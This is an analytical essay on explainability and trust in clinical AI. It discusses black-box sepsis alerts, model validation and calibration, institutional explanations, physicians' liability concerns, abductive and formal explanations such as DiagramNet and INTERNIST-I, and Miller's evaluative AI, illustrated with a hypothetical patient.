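*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, and calls London's comparison with lithium the best objection. One reply to London is that doctors who prescribe lithium know which facts they based their decision on, even if they do not know how the drug works. They can notice that a patient is much older than the people in the trials, and hold back. With a black box, they do not know which facts about the patient affected the output. Blackman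 and Veerapen respond that a doctor can compare the patient with the people whose data trained the system without knowing how the system weighs each fact. That works if the developer publishes a good description of those people and the doctor has time to read it.

A more serious difference is that drugs work more consistently across hospitals than models do. If a drug lowers blood pressure in one hospital, it will probably do so in another. A model's performance depends on how staff take images and keep records, which vary between hospitals. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. In testing it was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as a human expert. Its developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred images, but many photographs from real clinics were dim, blurred or off-centre.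 The system read these badly or not at all, and burdened the nurses who had to use it.

Mrs Novak's sepsis program could fail in the same way. Suppose another hospital starts using it, and nurses there take a blood culture from every patient with a fever. The culture order no longer reflects anyone's suspicion but still adds to the score, so the program overestimates the risk.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that when outside researchers tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, it had an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure. This means that if you picked at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would give the first a higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

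Explanations would probably not have revealed such a problem, because each alert would have listed a fever, a fast heart rate and other sensible factors. A doctor might spot one odd factor, but only counting false alarms over many patients would show that a program has become unreliable. For this kind of failure, testing on local patients is better than explaining individual alerts.

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, turns this idea into three promises that a developer should make and a hospital should check. First, the system's probabilities should match how often the predicted outcomes occur in patients. Second, the developer should state whom the system is for and show that it works about equally well across groups, such as by sex or ethnicity. Third, the system should become less certain when a patient is unlike those it learned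 from, and hand such cases to a human.

The first promise concerns calibration. One common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |pᵦ − oᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of patients in a band, N is the total number of patients, pᵦ is the average predicted risk in the band and oᵦ is the share who became ill. Suppose the sepsis program gives 100 patients a risk of 72% and another 400 a risk of 10%, and 40 patients in each group develop sepsis. The gap is 32 percentage points in the first band and zero in the second, so the overall error is only 6.4 points, even though more than half of the high-risk alerts were false. A hospital has to look at the bands separately, which is why Kelly also asks for a chart of them.

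Kelly wants the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer to repeat these checks every year, and whenever the model or patient population changes. If performance has dropped materially, the model might need to be recalibrated, retrained or suspended. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* supports continued checks for a similar reason, since patient populations change and a model can become outdated. Kelly admits that these measures often have no accepted threshold, and that some patient groups are too small to analyse separately.

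Even if the alert system is perfectly calibrated, no amount of validation will show Mrs Novak's doctor whether her alert is false. An uncertainty estimate might help if her case were unusual, but a clot in the lung can produce vital signs that would look ordinary in a patient with an infection. The doctor still needs evidence about her to find out which illness she has.

General-purpose LLMs also pose a difficulty, because London's comparison with drugs assumes that each system has a defined task, and clinicians ask tools like OpenEvidence about almost anything. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that evaluators should test even general-purpose models in the settings where clinicians will use them. Kelly's measures are mainly for models that sort patients into categories, and extending them to LLMs is so far only a possibility. A hospital could validate an LLM for drafting discharge letters,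 but it would learn little from this about the quality of the model's advice on a rare infection.

### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning think both sides of this debate put too much faith in technical solutions. They propose an "institutional explanation" of why clinicians should rely on a system in their own practice. It covers what the designers were trying to achieve, which patients' data the system learned from, how clinicians helped design it, how the developers tested it, and how often somebody will check that it still works.

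Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A consent form is enough for a patient before surgery because the patient already trusts the training, licensing and professional oversight behind the surgeon, not because the form is so informative. They think accuracy scores and heatmaps work the same way, and mean little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced them.

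A well-known pneumonia model shows how an institutional explanation might help. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors found this absurd because pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. The predicted risk was lower because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Supporters of explanation often use the case to show why people need to understand how a model works. London replies that the model was right about who would die under normal care, and would be wrong only if someone used it to decide who needed care.

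Theunissen and Browning point out that neither an accuracy score nor a typical explanation would have cleared this up. A feature attribution would have correctly identified asthma as the reason for the low predicted risk, but the doctors would have been as puzzled as before. They needed a sentence from the developers saying that the predictions assume patients will get the usual treatment. The developers may well have to look inside the model to discover that they need to say this. That is a reason to make models interpretable to developers, but it does not follow that doctors need an explanation with every prediction.

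Theunissen and Browning's other main example is an Epic model that predicted which patients would deteriorate. Many hospitals adopted it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although nobody had tested it independently. Doctors knew so little about the disease that this may have been a reasonable gamble. Eight months later, the virus, the patients, the treatments and doctors' knowledge had all changed, but the algorithm had not. To be honest about why it adopted a system, a hospital therefore has to state when that reason stops applying.

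They also describe one author's friend, who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to accept another round because a program had predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how the program was trained, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it. Even if the prediction was right, she had no way to judge how much weight to give it against more months of misery. Her situation is a real-life version of Holm's breast cancer case, although the missing information was mostly about the program's record.

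Theunissen and Browning's proposal is closer to London's than they suggest. They describe London as wanting to ignore explanations and build the most accurate algorithms possible, but London also wants developers to state what a system is for and hospitals to keep auditing it. They add that somebody has to tell clinicians about this, and that clinicians should help to design and test the system.

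An institutional explanation can also be plausible but untrue. A company can describe its safeguards more easily than it can maintain them, and hospitals do not always check. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals in which only 61% of those using predictive models tested accuracy on their own patients, and 44% checked for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for declining performance. Rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas evaluated their models less often than well-funded ones. A doctor in a small rural hospital may therefore have less reason to trust a program than a doctor using the same program at a large teaching hospital.

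### Liability, workflow and what moves adoption

Some distrust has little to do with whether the system is right. Mrs Novak's doctor could have a perfect explanation of her alert and still not know who is liable if following it harms her, and the program would be no easier to open on a busy ward.

In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said that validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important for adopting AI, and 86% said the same of data privacy assurances. Coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance and smooth integration with electronic records were also among the top requirements. Fewer than half considered it important that other physicians they knew were using a tool. Physicians also ranked regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust and make them more likely to adopt AI. On average, they ranked clear liability rules highest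 and monitoring of products already in use second.

The top requirements that the AMA lists do not include explanations of individual outputs. But a majority of physicians rated 19 of the 21 factors in the survey as important, so the absence of explanations from the top of the list does not mean that physicians do not care about reasons. What people say they need also does not fully predict what they do. Physicians' use of AI has grown quickly even though many are still waiting for clear liability rules, perhaps because much of that use is for lower-risk work.

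Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted the law to state clearly that the doctor has the final say. One also suggested that the company behind an AI system should share responsibility for its results. These wishes are in tension, because the more firmly the law gives the decision to the doctor, the more easily the company can blame the doctor.

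Supporters of explanation argue that black boxes leave doctors defenceless in court, because a doctor cannot show why it seemed reasonable to follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are already responsible for using MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare black-box AI with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors are free to depart from them. This comparison is also flawed, because experts who write a guideline can usually give reasons that a doctor can read and dispute.

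Explanations might even increase a doctor's liability. If two doctors follow the same wrong advice, one from a black box and the other from a program that displayed an obviously bad reason, the second seems more to blame. A court may also find documents about the system more useful than its explanation of one output. Blackman and Veerapen quote the view that expert witnesses would need to know how developers trained and tested the system, and might have to audit it themselves.

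They conclude that no argument so far shows that explanations are necessary when a clinician considers the output alongside everything else they know about the patient. They are persuaded, however, by the case against black boxes that make decisions autonomously. This is a fair reading of the debate, provided the clinician really does consider everything else. If an overworked doctor accepts every alert, the program is effectively making the decisions, even though the doctor is formally in charge.

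Surveys in Europe suggest that practical obstacles keep many willing doctors from using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* reports that 66.7% to 92.9% of Swiss eye doctors were willing to use AI, depending on which of ten diagnostic purposes they were asked about, but no more than 12.1% used it for any one purpose. Few had formal guidelines, and only 20.8% reported any use of AI at their institution. *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery* reports that surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland most often chose poor integration with existing systems as a barrier. Legal uncertainty and a shortage of validated tools were also among the main barriers.

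Explanations can make the workflow problem worse. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* describes a randomised trial of AI help with reports on electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves. The help did not change diagnostic performance, but the trial had only three physicians and could easily have missed an effect. The researchers thought that low trust in black boxes was one obstacle, but that showing the reasoning behind each part of a report would have slowed the work considerably. They also expected busy clinicians to skip any tool that required extra steps.

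Removing these obstacles would probably increase use, but it would not by itself make reliance more appropriate. Insurance that covers a doctor for following the sepsis program makes it safer for the doctor to follow any alert, good or bad. Validation results, by contrast, can give doctors a reason to trust a system less.

Clinicians want reasons as well as governance. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found that they wanted guidance on when to use AI and who would remain accountable, but also on how to interpret its outputs. The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* found that adoption depended on whether clinicians saw a system as interpretable, trustworthy, useful and easy to fit into their work. One of their concerns was whether they could explain its recommendation to the patient.

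## Explanations that set out diagnostic hypotheses

When doctors explain a recommendation to a patient, they usually talk about what might be wrong and how they plan to find out. An abductive explanation sets out diagnostic hypotheses they can use in that conversation. Its supporters expect clinicians to trust it because the reasoning resembles their own. The idea of abduction comes from philosophy, where it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

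### Suspecting and concluding

Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction, which applies a rule to a case, and induction, which draws a general conclusion from many cases. Abduction starts with a surprising fact and looks for a hypothesis that would explain it. In lectures at Harvard in 1903, Peirce said that if the fact would be a matter of course were the hypothesis true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

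A suspicion of this kind is useful only if someone tests it. *The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes diagnosis as a cycle of three kinds of reasoning. The doctor uses abduction to propose what might be wrong, deduction to work out what else they should find if a proposal is right, and induction to compare those expectations with the test results.

In one of their cases, a 54-year-old man felt sudden, severe chest pain on his way down to breakfast. He had never had such pain before. Doctors first suspected a heart attack or angina, although a clot in the lung or an inflamed pancreas can also cause chest pain. Each hypothesis predicts different findings. A heart attack usually changes the heart's electrical activity and releases enzymes from the damaged muscle, so the doctors ordered an electrocardiogram and a blood test for the enzymes.

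The doctors ruled out the heart conditions, and when they examined the man they heard a soft murmur. A scan showed that his aorta, the body's main artery, was enlarged. He had a dissection, in which the aorta's inner wall tears and blood forces its layers apart. The doctors gave him drugs to slow his heart and planned to line the damaged section with a stent. They revised their account of the case when they learned that his family had a history of an inherited disorder that weakens blood vessels. This suggested why his aorta had torn, and they arranged to screen his relatives.

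Pietarinen and Stanley say that doctors choosing which hypothesis to test first should consider how urgent each one is, as well as how likely. They also borrow Peirce's principle of economy, which means using money, time and thought where they will achieve most. In Mrs Novak's case, a clot may be less likely than pneumonia but still deserve an early test, because missing it could kill her.

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that when one hypothesis explains the evidence better than any rival, we may infer that it is true. He called this inference to the best explanation. It goes further than Peirce's reasoning, which only proposes a hypothesis for testing.

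At six in the morning, Mrs Novak's doctor has reason to suspect pneumonia in Peirce's sense, which is enough to justify a chest X-ray. To conclude in Harman's sense that she has it, the doctor would need to find that pneumonia explains her condition clearly better than the clot or the urinary infection does. Doctors often have to treat a patient before they can conclude anything. A doctor who gives antibiotics on a suspicion will keep looking for the clot, but may stop looking if they come to think the question is settled.

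Medical writers often conflate two meanings of abduction. *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* describes it both as producing ideas that need testing and as finding the "best explanation" for a set of observations. The difference matters for software because a list with pneumonia at the top could mean that the clinician should check for pneumonia first or that the patient has it.

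Researchers have tried to automate this kind of reasoning for half a century. The computer scientist Harry Pople published a paper on mechanising abduction in 1973 and then worked with the physician Jack Myers on INTERNIST-I, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine. The program gave a disease points for each finding the disease could explain. It took points away if the patient lacked findings the disease usually causes, or had important findings the disease didn't explain. When several diseases had similar scores, the program asked for information that would distinguish them. In 1982 Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers reported a test on 19 difficult published cases. The program did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print.

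### The case for showing hypotheses

A list of hypotheses may stop a doctor from settling on one too early. Pietarinen and Stanley cite research showing that primary care practitioners overestimate how likely their preferred diagnoses are, both before and after testing. Adults with rare diseases wait 5 to 19 years on average for the right diagnosis, depending on the study. A program that shows a plausible alternative next to the preferred diagnosis gives the doctor a reason to reconsider.

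Hypotheses also help the doctor decide what to do next, because each one suggests a test, which an attribution table does not. This seems to be the best argument for abductive explanation, because the doctor can check whether the explanation is right without knowing anything about the software. But while a clear X-ray would show that the program's leading hypothesis about Mrs Novak was probably wrong, the doctor would learn little from it about how often the program is wrong about other patients.

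Omar and AlAhmad (2026), in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, develop this into a general view of AI explanation that treats the system's account as the start of an inquiry. In their school example, a chatbot says that a student is at risk of failing because of low attendance and little engagement with the course materials. The teacher should treat these as possible causes, think of others, such as a heavy workload or poor access to the materials, and check them all against the evidence. Other people, including those the decision affects, should be able to challenge the result.

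Software that supported diagnostic inquiry would label hypotheses as hypotheses, state how uncertain they are and let people correct them. Omar and AlAhmad also define trust as provisional and open to revision, and say that an explanation alone does not warrant it. The proposal is sensible but conceptual, and nobody has tested it on a ward. Inquiry takes time, and a busy doctor may read only the first hypothesis on the list.

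Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can perform abduction. Pietarinen and Stanley say that machines do not produce new ideas about diagnoses and only support the later stages of testing. As a general claim about machines, this now looks wrong. Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026), in *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, point out that AI has since disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They accept this as evidence that language models can do one creative kind of abduction.

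Pierotti and Cremaschi still think that psychological diagnosis may be different. The same words or behaviour can have several explanations, and clinicians choose among them partly through their own emotional response to the patient, which a program does not share. They admit that clinical supervisors, who contribute to a diagnosis without meeting the patient, are a problem for this view. They say that evidence against it would include controlled studies in which AI systems produced equally good accounts of patients from the recorded information alone.

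The dispute matters less for Mrs Novak's doctor, because every likely cause of her fever is in the textbooks. The doctor needs the program to suggest the right causes more than original ones. Pierotti and Cremaschi's practical advice also applies to this doctor. They recommend treating AI outputs as provisional hypotheses and warn against mistaking a program's computed confidence for certainty about the patient.

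### A program with five hypotheses about a heartbeat

Most AI systems that offer hypotheses produce them separately from the diagnosis. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023), in *Diagrammatization*, built one that fits hypotheses to the evidence on the way to its answer. Their program, DiagramNet, diagnoses faults in the heart's valves from recordings of its sound. A healthy heart makes a "lub" and then a "dub" as its valves close. A faulty valve can add a murmur, and medical students learn to draw the way the murmur's loudness rises and falls:

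- With aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, the murmur grows louder and then softer between the lub and the dub.
- With mitral regurgitation, a leaking valve, it stays at one level between the lub and the dub.
- With mitral valve prolapse, a valve that gives way under pressure, there is a click, often followed by a level murmur.
- With mitral stenosis, another narrowed valve, the murmur comes after the dub. It starts with a click, fades to a rumble and rises again before the next lub.

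The fifth hypothesis is a normal heart with no murmur. The developers wrote each shape into the program as a set of straight lines whose slopes and turning points can vary.

DiagramNet first finds the part of the recording that contains the murmur and makes a quick initial diagnosis. It then takes each of the five shapes in turn and adjusts the lines until they match the recorded loudness as closely as possible. For each disease *d* it calculates how badly the adjusted shape still fits:

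error(*d*) = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*ₜ − *a*ₜ)²

Here *aₜ* is the recorded loudness at moment *t*, *sₜ* is the fitted shape's loudness at that moment, and *n* is the number of moments in the murmur. A small neural network uses the five errors and the murmur's timing to make a second diagnosis. The final diagnosis combines this with the quick diagnosis, and the user sees the shape for the chosen disease drawn in red over the recording.

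This is closer to Harman than to Peirce, since the program settles on one diagnosis. But it doesn't simply choose the shape that fits best. For a patient with mitral valve prolapse, which the program diagnosed correctly, the aortic stenosis shape had an error of 2.5 millionths, lower than the 3.3 for both prolapse and mitral stenosis. Lim and colleagues nevertheless say that the shapes for prolapse and mitral stenosis fitted best, and that the timing ruled out mitral stenosis. Timing cannot have excluded aortic stenosis, because its murmur occurs in the same part of the heartbeat as a prolapse murmur. The network must have learned from past cases how to weigh the errors, and the quick diagnosis already favoured prolapse almost completely. A doctor who assumed that the shape outlined in red had fitted best would therefore be wrong.

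The researchers cut 1,000 short recordings, 200 for each condition, into more than 14,000 one-second pieces. They trained the program on half and tested it on the rest, keeping all the pieces of a recording in the same half.

| Version of the program | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Basic network that only diagnoses | 86.0% |
| Network that also locates the murmur | 91.7% |
| Network that also reconstructs the murmur's loudness | 94.8% |
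| DiagramNet's quick diagnosis | 95.9% |
| DiagramNet's diagnosis from the fitted shapes and timing | 84.8% |
| DiagramNet's final diagnosis | 96.8% |

DiagramNet was nearly 11 percentage points more accurate than the basic network. Lim and colleagues credit its abductive reasoning, but the table suggests the hypotheses played a smaller role. The diagnosis based on the fitted shapes was slightly less accurate than the basic network's, and adding it to the quick diagnosis raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. The program does use the red outline to reach its answer, but most of the improvement seems to come from teaching the network where the murmur is and what it looks like.

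Seven medical students in their fourth or fifth year then tried the program on a total of 40 cases. For each case, they heard a recording, gave their own diagnosis, saw the program's diagnosis and finally saw either the murmur diagram or one of two saliency maps. One map marked the important moments on a timeline, and the other marked the important regions of a spectrogram, a chart of pitch over time. After seeing the explanation, students trusted the program in 12 of 14 cases with murmur diagrams, 8 of 13 with timelines and 5 of 13 with spectrograms. All but one student found the murmur diagram the most convincing.

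The study cannot show that this trust was well placed, because Lim and colleagues included only cases that the program had diagnosed correctly. One student reported seeing the murmur's volume as level at first, but clearly seeing it rise and fall once the red outline appeared. This change was an improvement because the program was right, but a red outline for the wrong disease might have changed what the student saw just as easily.

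The students' preference is also weak evidence about abduction, because they saw only the selected shape and not the alternatives. They had learned murmur diagrams at medical school and mostly did not know spectrograms, so familiarity alone could explain the result. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the hypotheses, the medical conventions and the diagrams separately. One student, torn between two diagnoses, asked for a differential diagnosis to help rule one out. In a later radiology trial, doctors did receive lists of possible diagnoses.

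### Explanations that guarantee an output

The formal abductive explanations that computer scientists use have little in common with these hypotheses except the name. Each one is a set of a patient's features that guarantees the program's decision, meaning that every possible patient who shares those features would get the same decision. Removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee.

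Suppose a simple sepsis program gives an alert if a patient has both a fever and high lactate, or if the patient has low blood pressure. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood for several reasons, including a lack of oxygen in the tissues. Mrs Novak has a fever and normal blood pressure, and a blood test now shows that her lactate is high, so the program gives an alert.

The explanation is {fever, high lactate}. Anyone with both will set off the alert, whatever their blood pressure. Neither is enough alone, because a patient with only one of them and normal blood pressure gets no alert. The set would still guarantee the alert if it included her normal blood pressure, but it would no longer be as small as possible.

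Some patients have more than one such explanation. If Mrs Novak's blood pressure fell as well, {fever, high lactate} would still guarantee the alert, and so would {low blood pressure} by itself.

SHAP scores come with no such guarantee, so formal explanations are an advance for anyone who wants to know exactly what a program will do. But they don't guarantee that the program is right about the patient. A runner with heatstroke can have a fever and high lactate without any infection. The program would still give an alert, and {fever, high lactate} would fully explain it. If a programmer changed the rule to give an alert for every patient in an even-numbered bed, {even-numbered bed} would explain those alerts just as fully.

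Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use formal explanations to check whether models rely on what they call critical symptoms, findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. For each patient with the critical symptoms, they first check that the model makes the diagnosis, then search for a formal explanation that leaves those symptoms out. If there is one, the model could have reached the same diagnosis without them, and Sonna and Grastien count the case as misaligned.

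The researchers tested three simple models on three public datasets: 569 breast tumours, 303 patients examined for heart disease, and 1,242 people who answered a survey about mental health in the technology industry. They identified the critical symptoms by searching the data for combinations of features that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis, not by asking clinicians. In the mental health data, the best combination covered only 16 people, so they did not pursue it.

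| Dataset | Cases with the critical combination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 180 | The best model was aligned in about 14% of them |
| Heart disease | 37 | The best model was misaligned in under 6%, the worst in about 14% |

None of the models missed a diagnosis in these cases. In the breast data, however, even the best model could usually have reached its answer another way. The heart result looks much better, but the gap between the best and worst models is only about three of the 37 patients.

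Sonna and Grastien recognise that their standard may be too strict, because a model can fail it by having a second good reason for an alert. Suppose Mrs Novak has low blood pressure and this is the critical symptom. Her alert would count as misaligned because fever and high lactate would also have triggered it. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose a looser test, which requires only one explanation to contain the critical symptom.

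A more serious problem is that the labels in the data appear to be reversed, so that the "critical symptoms" are really signs of health. Sonna and Grastien report 357 positive diagnoses among the breast tumours, but the original collection contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. Their critical combination also includes cell nuclei with few indentations in their outlines, which is typical of benign tumours. The heart data may have the same problem, since they report 165 positive cases and the standard version has 164 patients without heart disease. The formal method would not reveal this error, because its calculations would be correct either way. They describe the model, so someone has to check separately that a positive label means the patient has the disease.

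The method can still reveal something useful about a model. In the mental health data, three models predicted who had sought treatment. The feature that mattered most often was US citizenship for two of them and medical coverage for the third. Both may well affect whether people seek treatment, and seeing them would correct a clinician who had taken the predictions as a measure of illness.

### Whether familiar reasoning raises trust

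Sonna and Grastien, like Lim and colleagues, assume that clinicians will trust a system more if it reasons as they do. An older study, *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020), allows a rough test of that assumption. It used a Bayesian network, a model that represents how findings and conditions affect one another's probabilities. The network used information available in the first ten minutes at the hospital to predict whether badly injured patients would develop a disorder that stops their blood clotting properly.

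Kyrimi and colleagues' explanation listed the findings that raised the risk, such as blood in the chest, and those that lowered it, such as the absence of a broken thigh or other long bone. It then described how these findings affected the patient's tissues, through the severity of the injuries and the supply of oxygen. They say they were not aiming for inference to the best explanation. The program gave evidence for and against one prediction and did not compare rival diagnoses.

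To decide which findings were important, the program removed them one at a time and measured how much its prediction changed. This method is quick, but the researchers acknowledge that it can mislead. If Mrs Novak had a fever, high lactate and low blood pressure, removing any one of them would leave the simple sepsis alert in place, so all three would look unimportant.

Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases and said which findings mattered most. They then saw the model's prediction, with an explanation for half of the cases. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had named. Yet seeing an explanation did not detectably increase clinicians' trust in the prediction (p = 0.82, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of a difference).

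This is weak evidence against the assumption. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right. Most of these matched what the clinicians expected, so an explanation could add little. The measure of resemblance was also generous, because it ignored anything in the explanation that the clinician had not mentioned. The researchers also did not compare trust in explanations that resembled the clinician's reasoning with trust in those that didn't. Chanda and colleagues made that comparison for skin cancer and found almost no relation between resemblance and trust.

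The explanations may still have affected the clinicians' judgement. When patients had the clotting disorder, clinicians who saw an explanation rated the disorder as more likely than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). Explanations did not improve ratings for patients without the disorder, and they did not change what clinicians planned to do for either group. With so many comparisons, one result just under 0.05 could easily be chance. If the effect is real, an explanation can change how clinicians assess a patient without changing how much they say they trust the system, and a study that asked only about trust would miss it.

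### The best of a bad lot

Even a doctor who tests hypotheses carefully needs the right one to be among them. In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation only compares the hypotheses somebody has thought of. If the true hypothesis is not among them, the one chosen is false, even if it is the best of a bad lot.

DiagramNet has no shape for a leaking aortic valve, which also causes a murmur, so a patient with that condition would still get one of the program's five answers, together with a neat red outline. Lim and colleagues say developers have to supply the hypotheses by hand for each new use. A language model can draw on far more diseases, but it can display only a few, and the right one may not be among them.

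Doctors make the same mistake without computers. Pietarinen and Stanley also describe a 67-year-old woman who became intolerant and withdrawn over a summer and began to stumble. They say a doctor would typically consider early Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. An autopsy showed that she had Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease. A doctor who considered only Alzheimer's and Parkinson's would have reached the wrong diagnosis, however carefully they compared the two.

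Percentages can hide the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is right. Suppose a program divides 100% among three hypotheses and gives pneumonia 80%. If there is a 30% chance that all three are wrong, the probability of pneumonia is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The doctor sees 80%, and the program may be unable to estimate the 30%.

The usual reply to van Fraassen is that people do not choose their hypotheses at random. Doctors use medical knowledge to choose good candidates, and for common illnesses the right one is usually among them. This reply is true but least reassuring for unusual patients, with whom doctors most need help.

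Peirce's version of abduction works better than Harman's because testing can rule out every candidate diagnosis, and the doctor then looks for others. In the chest pain case, the doctors found the torn aorta after ruling out the heart conditions they had suspected first. Doctors can correct themselves this way only if they run a test that could rule out the diagnosis they favour.

Software could help by reporting how well its best hypothesis fits, as well as how it ranks. INTERNIST-I subtracted points from a disease for important findings it left unexplained. DiagramNet already calculates an error for each shape, so it could warn the user when all five fit badly. This would catch some bad lots but not all, since a wrong hypothesis can fit well. For the patient with a prolapsed valve, aortic stenosis had the lowest error.

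The three hypotheses for Mrs Novak's fever leave out an infected wound and a reaction to one of her drugs, either of which can cause a fever after an operation. A doctor who thinks of one of these needs to be able to add it and see the evidence, which evaluative AI allows.

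## Systems that test the clinician's own hypotheses

With evaluative AI, the doctor decides which conditions to consider and the program supplies the evidence for and against each. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) as an alternative to software that recommends an answer. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

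### How a recommendation narrows attention

Miller thinks most decision support works like Bluster. Once a program names an answer, people tend to fixate on it, looking for evidence about that answer and neglecting the others. Adding reasons may not help, because they support the recommendation. Even a program that explains why it chose pneumonia over a clot usually gives only reasons against the clot.

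People also often pay little attention to the reasons an AI gives. When Miller and colleagues watched expert board-game players use an AI assistant, many did not really engage with its recommendations or explanations. Miller also cites experiments in which people who did engage became overconfident, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, the best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. If this holds for other doctors, a list of possible diagnoses is not enough, because a doctor can read the whole list without seriously testing any of them.

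Researchers had already tried to make people think before they saw a recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, on 199 lay people. Some had to request the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others had to decide for themselves first. Miller reports that these designs reduced over-reliance slightly but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked them least. Buçinca and colleagues attributed this to people's dislike of mental effort.

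HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study that suggests having users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. Miller objects that this approach, known as cognitive forcing, only delays the AI's answer. The program still explains one answer and doesn't help users with the alternatives.

### Explaining the patient instead of the program

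Miller compares the two designs by the reasoning each requires of the doctor:

| | Recommendation with an explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The AI's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
| What the hypotheses are about | The AI's reasoning | The patient's condition |
| Evidence | Information about the model | Findings for and against each condition |
| What the doctor judges | What led the AI to its diagnosis | How likely each condition is |

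The doctor reasons abductively about the software in the left column and about the patient in the right. With an abductive explanation, the doctor also reasons about the patient, but the program has already chosen the hypotheses. Miller wants software to assist the doctor's abduction instead of reporting its own.

Suppose Mrs Novak's doctor arrives at her bed suspecting pneumonia. A program that makes recommendations displays "pneumonia" and lists her fever, fast breathing and new cough as reasons. These are the findings that made the doctor suspect pneumonia, so the doctor becomes more confident without learning anything. If the doctor asks why it isn't a clot, the program lists her blood thinner and a fever higher than a clot usually causes.

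A program that gives an abductive explanation shows the doctor its three hypotheses. The doctor now sees that some of the evidence fits a clot and may order a scan, but the list does not include an infected wound.

With evaluative AI, the doctor selects pneumonia and sees the evidence for and against it, including the patient's normal oxygen level. They then try a clot and, finally, an infected wound. For the wound, the program finds that the patient has a fever after an operation, but also that a nurse recorded a clean, dry wound last night. The doctor orders a chest X-ray and decides to scan for a clot if the X-ray is clear. This is the best of the three consultations, but only because the doctor kept asking. If they had stopped after pneumonia, they would have seen less about the clot than the list would have given them.

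This problem is less severe in Miller's own example. A program for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely, without choosing among them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

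### How a program weighs the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version using a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how common a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how common it is if one of the alternatives is true:

weight = log [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | alternatives) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference. Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a new cough, compared with 20% of similar patients whose fever has another cause. The cough is four times as common with pneumonia, so its weight is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. Learning of the cough would raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 30% to 63%.

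That starting figure matters because the weights don't include how common a disease is. Findings that multiply the odds of a disease by 50 would look very strong on a chart, but if only one in 1,000 of the patients being assessed has the disease, its probability after those findings is still below 5%. Le and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by using equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses. Diseases are not equally common, so a medical version would need to show how common each one is next to the evidence.

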